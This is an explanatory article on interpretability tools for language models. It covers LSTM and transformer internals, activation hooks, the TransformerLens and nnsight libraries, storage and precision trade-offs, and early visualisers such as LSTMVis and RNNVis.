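# Interpretability tools for inspecting recurrent and transformer language models

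## What is inside a language model and how inspection tools are compared

Interpretability tools for language models are programs that record and display the numbers a model computes while it processes text, so that a person can study how the model turns input into output. The display may be a heatmap over the words of a sentence or a searchable catalogue of the model's internal units. The newest tools translate an internal vector into an English sentence.

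Interpretability tools exist because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings by hand. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Older language software was easier to inspect because, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) write in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, engineers often built it on properties a linguist would recognise, such as syntactic categories, and people could at least in theory look up how much importance a system gave to each.

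Barez and colleagues list Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study among the early attempts to look inside a network. Elman charted the internal state of a small recurrent network word by word. By 2015 researchers were inspecting the neurons of recurrent models by hand and had found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Transformers, introduced in 2017, gave tool builders a different set of quantities to visualize.

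### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole sequence breaks down into a chain of smaller predictions. For the three words "Marie lost her", with the upright bar read as "given":

$$P(\text{Marie lost her})=P(\text{Marie})\times P(\text{lost}\mid\text{Marie})\times P(\text{her}\mid\text{Marie lost})$$

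Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the text in a large corpus. To generate text, a program samples a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

The last step is the same in recurrent models and transformers. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

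### Recurrent models

A recurrent model takes one token at a time and carries a vector of fixed size from each step to the next. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, the paper on a tool for viewing these vectors, write the update as

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, and RNN is the same learned function at every step. The prediction comes straight from the hidden state, with $W$ and $b$ as learned parameters:

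$$p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

By the time a recurrent model reaches the hundredth word, anything it retains about the first has passed through ninety-nine updates. This makes early information hard to preserve, but the model is easy to inspect because it has one vector per word, and each coordinate can be plotted as a line over time.

The classic recurrent model is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. Gates control what enters and leaves the cell state. A gate is a vector of values, normally between 0 and 1, that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies into another vector coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate scales the old cell state, the input gate scales a set of new candidate values, and the two results are added to give the new cell state. An output gate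 then scales a squashed copy of the cell state to give the hidden state $h_t$. Suppose one coordinate of the cell state is 0.8, with a forget gate of 0.9, a candidate value of −0.4 and an input gate of 0.5. The new value is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52.

If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the coordinate never changes, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM Networks* gives an example from language of why this is useful. The cell state might store the gender of the current subject for choosing a later pronoun, then erase it when a new subject appears. This illustrates what a cell could do, and people build inspection tools to find out whether a given cell does it. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as a "fast" state, which changes completely at each step, and $c$ as a "slow" one, which keeps part of its old value. Strobelt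 and colleagues found $c$ easier to work with than $h$.

### One token through a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. In their transformer, a single attention step connects any two positions, whereas in a recurrent model the path between two words grows with the distance between them. They built the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the output. Language models usually keep only the output stack, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions.

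*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyze, and much of the interpretability literature has adopted it. The central object in this form is the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer adds its output to.

Take "Marie lost her" again and follow the last position. The model first looks up a vector for "her" in a table of embeddings. This vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. The original design also adds a vector that encodes the position, because attention has no other information about word order. The sum is the residual stream as it enters the first layer. Each layer then makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token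 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in the form still current for large models, here with $x$ for the stream:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head averages the values in those proportions. For all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices,

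$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights come out as zero. Otherwise it could simply copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

In this example with invented numbers, the query for "her" is (2, 1, 0, 0), so $d_k$ is 4 and the divisor is 2.

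| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| lost | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| her | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weighted average of the values is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33). A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, maps this pair back to the full width of the stream. The head adds the result to the stream at the position of "her", which now contains information from "Marie".

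Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, Marie's share would be 0.87 instead of 0.67. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64. If the components of query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot products have a typical size of 8, large enough for softmax to give nearly all the weight to one position. The researchers suspected that this left gradients too small for training to work well.

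If Marie's value were (0, 0) instead, the attention weight would still be 0.67 and a heatmap of the weights would look the same, but the head would no longer move anything from "Marie" to "her". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights explain a prediction. Elhage and colleagues separate the head's operation into two parts. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes from, and this is the only part that a heatmap of attention weights shows. The value and output matrices determine what the head takes and how it writes it.

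The feed-forward network comes next and treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer vector (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers just after the nonlinearity are the activations of the layer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe each neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

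A single neuron is more likely to mean something by itself than a single coordinate of the residual stream, though this is not guaranteed. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything. Neurons lack this symmetry because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. The stream is also crowded, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do remove it, by writing the negative of what they read.

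After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, and softmax turns them into next-token probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well, with a separate term for the original embedding, for every head and for every feed-forward layer. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block and once more at the end, makes the bookkeeping a little less clean.)

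All of this produces far more numbers than anyone can look at, so any display has to leave some out. The decoder of the original transformer has 6 layers with 8 masked attention heads each. On a text of 100 tokens, each of these heads computes 5,050 unmasked attention weights, for a total of about 242,000 across the 48 heads. GPT-3 is larger still, with 96 layers.

### Weights, activations and gradients

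Weights are the numbers in the learned matrices. Training changes them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes from those weights for one particular input, so a tool has to run the model to get them. They include hidden states, neuron activations, logits and, despite their name, attention weights.

A gradient measures how much one number would change if another changed slightly. Training uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to each weight to update the weights. Inspection tools more often take the gradient of one output, such as the logit of a single token, with respect to the vectors of the input tokens, and shade each input token by the size of its gradient.

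Such shading is easy to overinterpret. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the gradient explains variation in the output rather than the output itself. In their example, it shows what would make an image more or less a car, not what makes it a car. In the toy function $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the squared gradients are 4 and 1, so $x_1$ looks more important. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives scores of 2 and 10, which add up to the actual output of 12 and put $x_2$ first. Two tools could therefore give opposite rankings for the same prediction, even with both working correctly.

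### Four questions for comparing tools

Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, sorted the visualization tools of their day by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. Four of these matter most for language models. In a hypothetical project from the survey, model developers (who) plot neuron activations (what) after training (when) to interpret what the model has learned (why).

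The survey gives four reasons why people inspect models: to understand them, to debug and improve them, to compare them and select one, and to teach. Comparing differs from debugging because the candidates may all work acceptably, and the user still has to choose one.

The survey divides tool users (the *who*) into three groups, in descending order of expertise. Model developers build and train networks professionally and want detailed control. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks, and typically apply a known architecture or download a trained model. Non-experts usually have no prior knowledge of deep learning, and tools for them are mostly educational. The groups overlap. For instance, Hohman and colleagues discuss LSTMVis under model users, while its creators divided users into architects, trainers and end users and designed it for the first two.

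*What* a tool shows may be the architecture, the weights, the activations and gradients of individual units, whole layers as points in a high-dimensional space, or aggregates such as accuracy or the average response to a group of inputs. Tools also differ in *when* they are used, which may be during training, after it, or both. A tool used during training typically runs alongside it and redraws its charts as new measurements come in, so that a developer can stop a failing run early. A tool used after training takes a finished model as its input.

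The scheme still works fairly well, even though most of the work it classified was on image networks and transformers were only a year old at the time. Attention weights and residual streams fit easily under *what*.

### Interpretation, explanation and mechanism

Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed definition, and they borrow Montavon and colleagues' distinction between interpretation and explanation. An interpretation maps an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of", such as text or images, but not a space of word vectors. An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to a particular decision. For example, working out which kinds of phrase a model's "negative review" output stands for is interpretation, while highlighting "dull" and "overlong" in one review that the model marked negative is explanation.

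Neither definition requires anyone to know how the network computes its answer. Montavon and colleagues say they want to characterise what a model does from the outside, setting aside its inner workings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that an after-the-fact account can explain a prediction without revealing the mechanism that produced it. In one of his examples, one model learns to act and a second, trained on explanations from human players, describes the first model's strategy in words. The description may sound plausible and still misrepresent how the first model decides.

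Lipton contrasts such after-the-fact accounts with transparency, which he defines in several senses. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, and no modern language model comes close. A weaker sense requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning. Much of the work on neurons and features is an attempt to establish this weaker transparency in models that were not designed to have it.

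Another criticism draws on psychology. Hohman and colleagues report Miller's argument that AI researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, and that explanations will succeed only if they have a structure people accept. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it is in tension with Lipton's fear that a system tuned to satisfy its audience will produce persuasive but wrong explanations. A tool can be acceptable to users without being faithful to the model, or the reverse.

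None of the four questions covers faithfulness, so a comparison has to add it. Belinkov and Glass describe a 2017 machine translation study that shows the difficulty. A classifier trained on a translation model's internal sentence vectors could recover tense about 90% of the time, but the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Some of the tense information in the vectors therefore never reached the output. A viewer could have drawn the wrong conclusion even from an accurate display of those vectors.

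To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. Belinkov and Glass cite an early attempt from 2018, in which researchers used a recurrent model's hidden states to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. When the prediction was wrong, they altered a hidden activation partway through the sentence. Agreement improved and remained better for the rest of the sentence, but the researchers did not report the effect on the model's overall quality. Barez and colleagues use interventions of this kind to distinguish causal from correlational evidence. They add that a mechanism confirmed this way may be one of several producing the same behaviour, and that finding it does not guarantee control over the model.

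## Recording a model's internal values

An interpretability tool can read a model's weights from the file that the user downloads. It has to copy the activations it needs during a run, because an ordinary run returns only the logits and discards most activations once later layers have used them.

### Hooks

Most tools copy activations with hooks. A hook is a function that a programmer attaches to one part of a model and that runs whenever that part runs. Most research on open models uses PyTorch, a programming library that builds networks from nested modules. Each layer of a language model is a module, and so are its attention and feed-forward parts and the individual matrix multiplications inside them. A hook can run just before a module and receive its input, or just after it and receive its output.

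When the run reaches that point, PyTorch passes the array of values to the hook. The hook can save a copy under a name, which programmers call caching. If the hook returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. If it returns a different array of the same shape, every later layer computes from the new values. Researchers can therefore use hooks to intervene on a model as well as to record its values. PyTorch also allows hooks on the backward pass, which computes gradients.

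Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF* using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The prompt is "The truth is the". They place a hook in a middle layer, just before the last matrix of the feed-forward network, where the input is the neurons' activations. At the last token position, the hook sets three of these activations to 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". This is evidence that forcing the three neurons to a high value can reverse the answer, but it doesn't establish whether they play that role in ordinary text.

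A hook that a programmer forgets to remove keeps acting on later runs and can spoil their results without an error message. The library TransformerLens removes hooks automatically after a run if the user attaches them through its standard function, but according to its guide *The Hook System*, hooks attached by hand stay in place until the user clears them.

Values can also be recorded at slightly the wrong point in the model. Hugging Face Transformers, the library most people use to load open models, can return hidden states without any hooks, but it applies the model's final normalisation to the last of these states and not to the others. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate layers, would then normalise the last state twice. In *LensLapse*, a paper on a browser-based viewer of training history, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) measured logit errors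 of up to 0.59 from this mistake. They avoid it by hooking the raw output of every layer, and they check that the lens reproduces the model's own logits when applied to the last layer.

### Saved files and live access

Some tools separate recording from viewing. AttViz, a browser tool for viewing attention (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020), comes with Python scripts that run a trained model on a set of texts and save its predictions and attention values to a JSON file, which the user then opens in the browser. LSTMVis also reads hidden states from a file that the user prepares in advance.

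Viewing a saved file requires no graphics processor, and everyone who opens it sees the same numbers. However, the file covers only texts chosen beforehand. It also rules out interventions, because changing a number in the file has no effect on a model that is no longer running. Škrlj and colleagues also warn that several million examples can exhaust the memory of the user's computer.

With live access, the model stays loaded while the user works. The user can type a new sentence or overwrite an internal value and see how the output changes, but someone has to supply the hardware. LensLapse provides saved results for a set of prepared prompts and runs the model live for anything else the user types.

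### TransformerLens

The same parts have different names in different model families. As Dumas notes in *nnterp*, the layers of GPT-2 are under `transformer.h` and those of LLaMA under `model.layers`, so a hook written for one fails on the other. TransformerLens uses the same names across families. In its current version, `blocks.5.hook_out` is the residual stream after the sixth layer (counting starts at zero). One command runs a model and returns a cache of its activations under these names.

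Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, frustrated by how little public software there was for looking inside models. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, is credited as the inspiration for the library's core features.

Until 2026, TransformerLens reimplemented every supported model in its own code so that the same analysis code would work on all of them. Each new architecture took considerable effort to add, and any difference from the original could cause bugs. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, keeps the original Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter that attaches the standard hooks. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, and the count has since passed 50 architecture families. They include Mamba, a state-space model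 that carries a fixed-size state from token to token, much as a recurrent model does. Support for Mamba is still experimental. The old loading method still works, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

The change also affects the recorded numbers. Older versions adjusted the weights on loading to simplify analysis. For example, they centred the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 might become 1, 0 and −1, and softmax gives the same probabilities for both. They also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, which changed the vectors there. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. Two researchers using different versions or settings can therefore correctly record different values at the same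 point in the same model.

### nnsight and NDIF

nnsight is a Python package from a team based at Northeastern University. It works with any PyTorch network and keeps each model's own names for its parts, although Dumas's nnterp adds uniform names on top. The user opens a block of code and writes ordinary Python as if the internal values were already there. nnsight carries out these instructions when the model reaches the relevant modules. Setting the three "truth" neurons takes three lines this way, against six with a plain PyTorch hook. Version 0.8.4, from November 23, 2026, includes wrappers for Hugging Face models, image generators and vLLM, a program for running language models at high speed.

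In the 2024 design, nnsight turns the user's code into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. The graph lists the user's operations and the model values that each one reads or replaces. It cannot contain a loop. A user can write a value from layer 5 into layer 20, but cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

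Users can save such a graph to a file or send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that uses this to run nnsight experiments on large open models. When the user adds `remote=True` to the code, the experiment runs on NDIF's machines. Northeastern developed the service with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It is free for researchers, who register for a key on NDIF's *Get Started* page. The hosted models include Llama-3.1-405B, and NDIF can load other models, including checkpoints, on request.

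Few research groups could run a model of that size themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1 terabyte of memory, spread over many processors. They examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. More capable open models were available by then, so the researchers suspect that cost and engineering partly explain the use of weaker models.

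NDIF saves money by letting many users share one loaded copy of a model. Garcon's users ran arbitrary code on the model, so they could not safely share a copy and each needed their own. Sharing also saves time because the model is already loaded when a request arrives, though sending the request adds a roughly constant delay. Even excluding loading time, NDIF ran the team's test intervention faster than a local cluster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

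In 2024, speed was little reason to prefer one library over another for work on a local machine. Activation patching copies a value from one run of a model into another. On Llama-3.1-8B, nnsight, TransformerLens and two alternatives each took about a third of a second to do this for a batch of 32 examples. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took 5 or 6, probably because TransformerLens converted the weights to its own format.

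Speed matters more when a researcher wants to record activations from a large body of text. *vLLM-Lens* presents a tool built for this. It extracted activations 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, though its developers ran the comparison on the cluster they had optimised it for and acknowledge that this may have favoured their tool. It was also 10.6 times as fast as a version of nnsight that newer releases have since replaced.

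### How much space the values take

Consider a model with 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 2 bytes per number, running on a text of 2,000 tokens. Saving one vector per layer and token takes

$$32 \times 2{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.52 \text{ GB}$$

The text itself would fit in about 10 kilobytes. Attention maps are larger, because each head has a weight for every pair of positions. With 32 heads per layer, the full maps take

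$$32 \times 32 \times 2{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.2 \text{ GB}$$

Half of this is zeros, since no position can attend to a later one, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives the attention pattern as a full square for each head. The vectors grow in proportion to the length of the text and the maps with its square:

| Saved from all 32 layers | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
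|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector per token | 0.52 GB | 5.2 GB |
| Neuron activations, 16,384 per token | 2.1 GB | 21 GB |
| Attention maps, 32 heads per layer | 8.2 GB | 819 GB |

Tools therefore rarely keep everything. In TransformerLens, the user can pass a filter that names the values to cache. The residual stream after a single layer takes only 16 megabytes in this example. A logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary at every layer and position, but LensLapse keeps only the ten most likely tokens at each, along with the probabilities of a few tokens that it tracks through training.

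### Attention maps that the model never stores

Fast attention programs, of which FlashAttention is the best known, never build the full attention maps. On a graphics processor, writing a large matrix to main memory and reading it back can take longer than the arithmetic, so FlashAttention works through the positions in small blocks and keeps only running totals.

In the three-word example from the previous section, the scaled scores for "Marie", "lost" and "her" were 2, 0 and 1, and the values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the first block contains "Marie" and "lost". The program subtracts the highest score so far, 2, from each score and exponentiates the results, which gives 1 and 0.135. It keeps their sum, 1.135, and the weighted sum of the values, (1, 0.135). The next block contains "her", whose score of 1 gives 0.368. The totals become 1.503 and (1.368, 0.503). Dividing the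 weighted sum by 1.503 gives (0.91, 0.33), the same result as before. If a later block contained a score above 2, the program would rescale both totals before adding that block.

The program never writes out the attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. It cannot compute the final weight for "Marie" until it has processed every score, and by then it has moved on from that block. A hook placed after the attention module therefore receives the correct output but not the attention weights.

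A tool can get around this by switching the model to ordinary attention, which builds the full map but is slower and needs more memory, or by saving the queries and keys and recomputing the map for whichever head the user wants to see. In the example above, one head's map takes only 8 megabytes. Recomputing is enough for viewing the map, but changing an attention weight requires ordinary attention, because the weight has to exist during the run. TransformerLens computes the map from the scores itself and passes it through a hook, where the user can read or replace it.

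### Precision

Another way to save space is to store each number less precisely. Okada and colleagues tested whether this changes what a viewer shows. They used Pythia-70M, a small open model from a family with 154 published checkpoints per model, and ran the logit lens on 16 prompts at three of the checkpoints. They then counted how often each format gave the same top prediction as the original 32-bit model. These are the results for the final layer:

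| Storage format | Size | Step 8,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 283 MB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16-bit, with 32-bit computation | 142 MB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit, one scale per channel | 72 MB | 95% | 85% | 71% |
| 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 71 MB | 88% | 69% | 52% |

At the last checkpoint, the cruder 8-bit format changed almost half of the top predictions. Okada and colleagues attribute the decline to unusually large weights that emerge during training. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which must cover the whole range of the weights. If the largest weight in a matrix is 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart. If one weight grows to 10, they are about 0.08 apart, and a weight of 0.03 rounds to zero. Using a separate scale for each channel (one row or column of the matrix) limits this loss of precision to the channel with the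 large weight.

LensLapse stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, because computing in 16 bits as well changed 5 of 56 top predictions in a smaller check at the last checkpoint.

Pythia-70M is very small by current standards, and its two most likely tokens may often have nearly equal probabilities, so a small error can swap them. A larger model might be less affected, but the test did not include one. Even so, a viewer that loads an 8-bit copy to save memory may accurately show a model that differs noticeably from the original. This is not a problem if the 8-bit copy is the one people use.

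### Closed models

Hooks require access to the running model, which companies that sell closed models do not give outsiders. Customers send text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They cannot see the weights, hidden states, attention weights or gradients, and they cannot overwrite internal values.

NDIF does not change this, since it can host only models whose weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer a similar service for a closed model and keep its weights secret, because users would send in experiments and receive only the results. They encourage companies to do so but accept that they may have business or safety reasons for secrecy. Without such a service, only a company's own staff and people it gives access to can use the tools in the following sections on its closed models.

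## Viewing the hidden states of recurrent models

The numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so early researchers studied hidden states by checking which words produced similar ones. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. Each word was represented by a vector with a single 1 in its own position. Elman then grouped the hidden states by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar vectors or groups until they form a single tree. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches, with smaller branches for groups such as animate nouns and transitive verbs. Since the input vectors were all equally different from one another, the network could only have learned these classes from word order.

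*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) clustered the hidden states of a simple recurrent network trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. The clusters reflected a string's whole path through the grammar, to the extent that the path mattered for prediction.

A cluster tree shows which hidden states are similar, but not which of their numbers make them similar or how any one number changes over the course of a text.

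### Single units that track quotes and brackets

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They inspected one unit (a coordinate of the cell state) at a time by printing a passage and colouring each character by the unit's value there, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

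Some units had an obvious function. One switched on inside quotation marks. Another had a high activation at the start of each line that fell with every character until the line break, so it effectively measured line length. In the Linux code, units responded to comments, to the brackets after an `if`, and to indentation, with stronger responses at deeper levels.

In one example, the quotation unit stayed on for about 230 characters. Training sent gradients back only 100 characters, so the unit could not have learned to stay on that long directly. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that it learned from short quotations and then generalised to long ones.

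They also counted how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which they took as a sign of long memory. But 0.9 is a low cutoff for this, because a unit whose forget gate stays at exactly 0.9 keeps about 0.003% of its value after 100 characters, while one at 0.999 keeps about 90%. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017), which discusses the same two displays, describes such gate statistics as hard to interpret.

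Karpathy and colleagues have indirect evidence that the LSTM uses distant information. It predicted better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, including on special characters that depend on distant context. This comparison doesn't identify which units are responsible, and the researchers did not alter the units to see whether predictions got worse.

### LSTMVis: lines instead of heatmaps

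Colouring a text by the activation of one unit at a time is slow when a layer has hundreds of units, and it shows only patterns that appear in a single unit. LSTMVis lets the user search for groups of units that respond together.

At the time, researchers usually showed a whole hidden state as a heatmap, with a row for each unit, a column for each word and colour for the value. Strobelt and colleagues tried this in an early prototype and abandoned it. A heatmap becomes unwieldy as the number of units grows, and people read values less accurately from colour than from position. Placing units side by side also suggests that they are related, although their order is arbitrary.

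LSTMVis draws each hidden unit as a line across the sentence, with the line's height showing the unit's value at each word. All the lines share one plot, so the order of the units doesn't affect how it looks. In the first version, users selected units by adjusting a small bracket at each word. They found this cumbersome for longer phrases and felt disconnected from the text, so the designers added a threshold and let users select words directly.

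A unit counts as "on" at a word if its value there is at least the threshold, $\ell$. When the user drags across a phrase, LSTMVis selects every unit that is on for the whole phrase. The user can also require the units to be off at the word before or after, which selects those that turn on when the phrase starts or turn off when it ends.

Suppose a model has five units, the threshold is 0.5, and the user selects "the old house":

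| Unit | the | old | house | On throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | no |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | no |

The selected set $S_1$ is {1, 2, 4}. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would leave only unit 1. Unit 5 is as steady as any of the others, but it is excluded because strongly negative values count as off. The search would therefore miss a unit that marked noun phrases by going negative.

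### Finding similar phrases

LSTMVis then looks for other stretches of text that would have led to a similar selection. For a candidate that runs from word $a$ to word $b$, it collects the units that are on throughout:

$$S_2=\{c : h_{t,c}\ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a\le t\le b\}$$

It ranks candidates by the number of units they share with the selection, $|S_1\cap S_2|$. If two candidates tie, the one with fewer additional units on comes first, which means the one with the smaller union $|S_1\cup S_2|$. If they still tie, the formula puts the longer one first. Four invented candidates would rank like this:

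| Rank | Candidate | Units on throughout | Shared | Union | $b-a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a very small boat | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | her new car | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | my first job | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | left quickly | 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The tie-breaks matter because a fragment of a phrase shares at least as many units with the selection as the full phrase does. Any unit that is on throughout "her new car" is also on throughout "new car", which ranks lower only because it is shorter or has additional units on.

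Datasets often contain more than a million words, so the program scores only stretches of text where some minimum number of the selected units are on. It lists the 50 highest-scoring stretches, one per row, and can colour their words by part of speech or another label that the user supplies.

### What LSTMVis found in brackets and newspaper text

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of brackets and digits, where they knew what the model had to learn. Brackets nest up to four deep, and each digit gives the depth at its position. They trained a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer on this language. Even before they selected anything, the lines moved mostly at brackets. When they selected "(4", the tool picked out several units that were on at depth four and matched other depth-four stretches of various lengths. The same units were also on in an empty pair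 of brackets at that depth, so they were not simply responding to the digit 4.

The second test used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units and newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a collection that linguists have labelled for grammar. The researchers selected the phrase "a very marked improvement" and required the units to switch off at "improvement". All the matches shown were noun phrases, and they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases.

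These were two hand-picked queries, and Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or reject a hypothesis by itself. Outside the tool, they recorded which units stayed on throughout each labelled noun and verb phrase in part of the Treebank. They then reduced these on-off patterns to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Noun phrases and verb phrases separated in the plot. Compared with the query matches, this is much better evidence that the model's states distinguish the two kinds of phrase. It doesn't establish that the model uses the distinction to predict words, because nobody changed the units to see whether the predictions changed.

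In text, few units were interpretable on their own, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas, which are much the same examples that Karpathy and colleagues had made famous. Single units were easier to interpret in a model trained on pop-song chords, where one unit switched on at the start of a common progression and off when it resolved. Biologists have also used the tool on DNA sequences.

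The line plot becomes hard to read as a whole above about 500 units. The designers tried pruning units and compressing them into fewer dimensions, but found the results harder to interpret because the display lost its connection to the data.

### RNNVis: average responses to words

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents RNNVis, which handles more units by showing averages instead of individual traces. The team built it after finding that nearly every word changes nearly every unit, and that one unit may respond to many words.

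Their basic measure is the expected response, the average change in the hidden state when the model reads a given word $w$:

$$\hat{s}(w)=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t=w}\left(h_t-h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in the data. If "never" occurs three times and changes a unit by −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, that unit's expected response to "never" is −0.3. The averaging is necessary because a word's effect depends on the words before it. For an LSTM, the tool uses changes in the cell state. It describes each unit by the words with the largest positive or negative responses, so unlike LSTMVis, it doesn't ignore negative values.

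The responses form a table with a row for each word and a column for each unit. A co-clustering algorithm groups the rows and columns at the same time, so that the words in one group tend to affect the same group of units. RNNVis draws each group of units as a "memory chip" made of small squares and each group of words as a word cloud. Orange lines between them show positive responses, and blue lines show negative ones. RNNVis can handle up to 20 groups and 2,000 units. A row of small bar charts shows how each group of units changes over a sentence.

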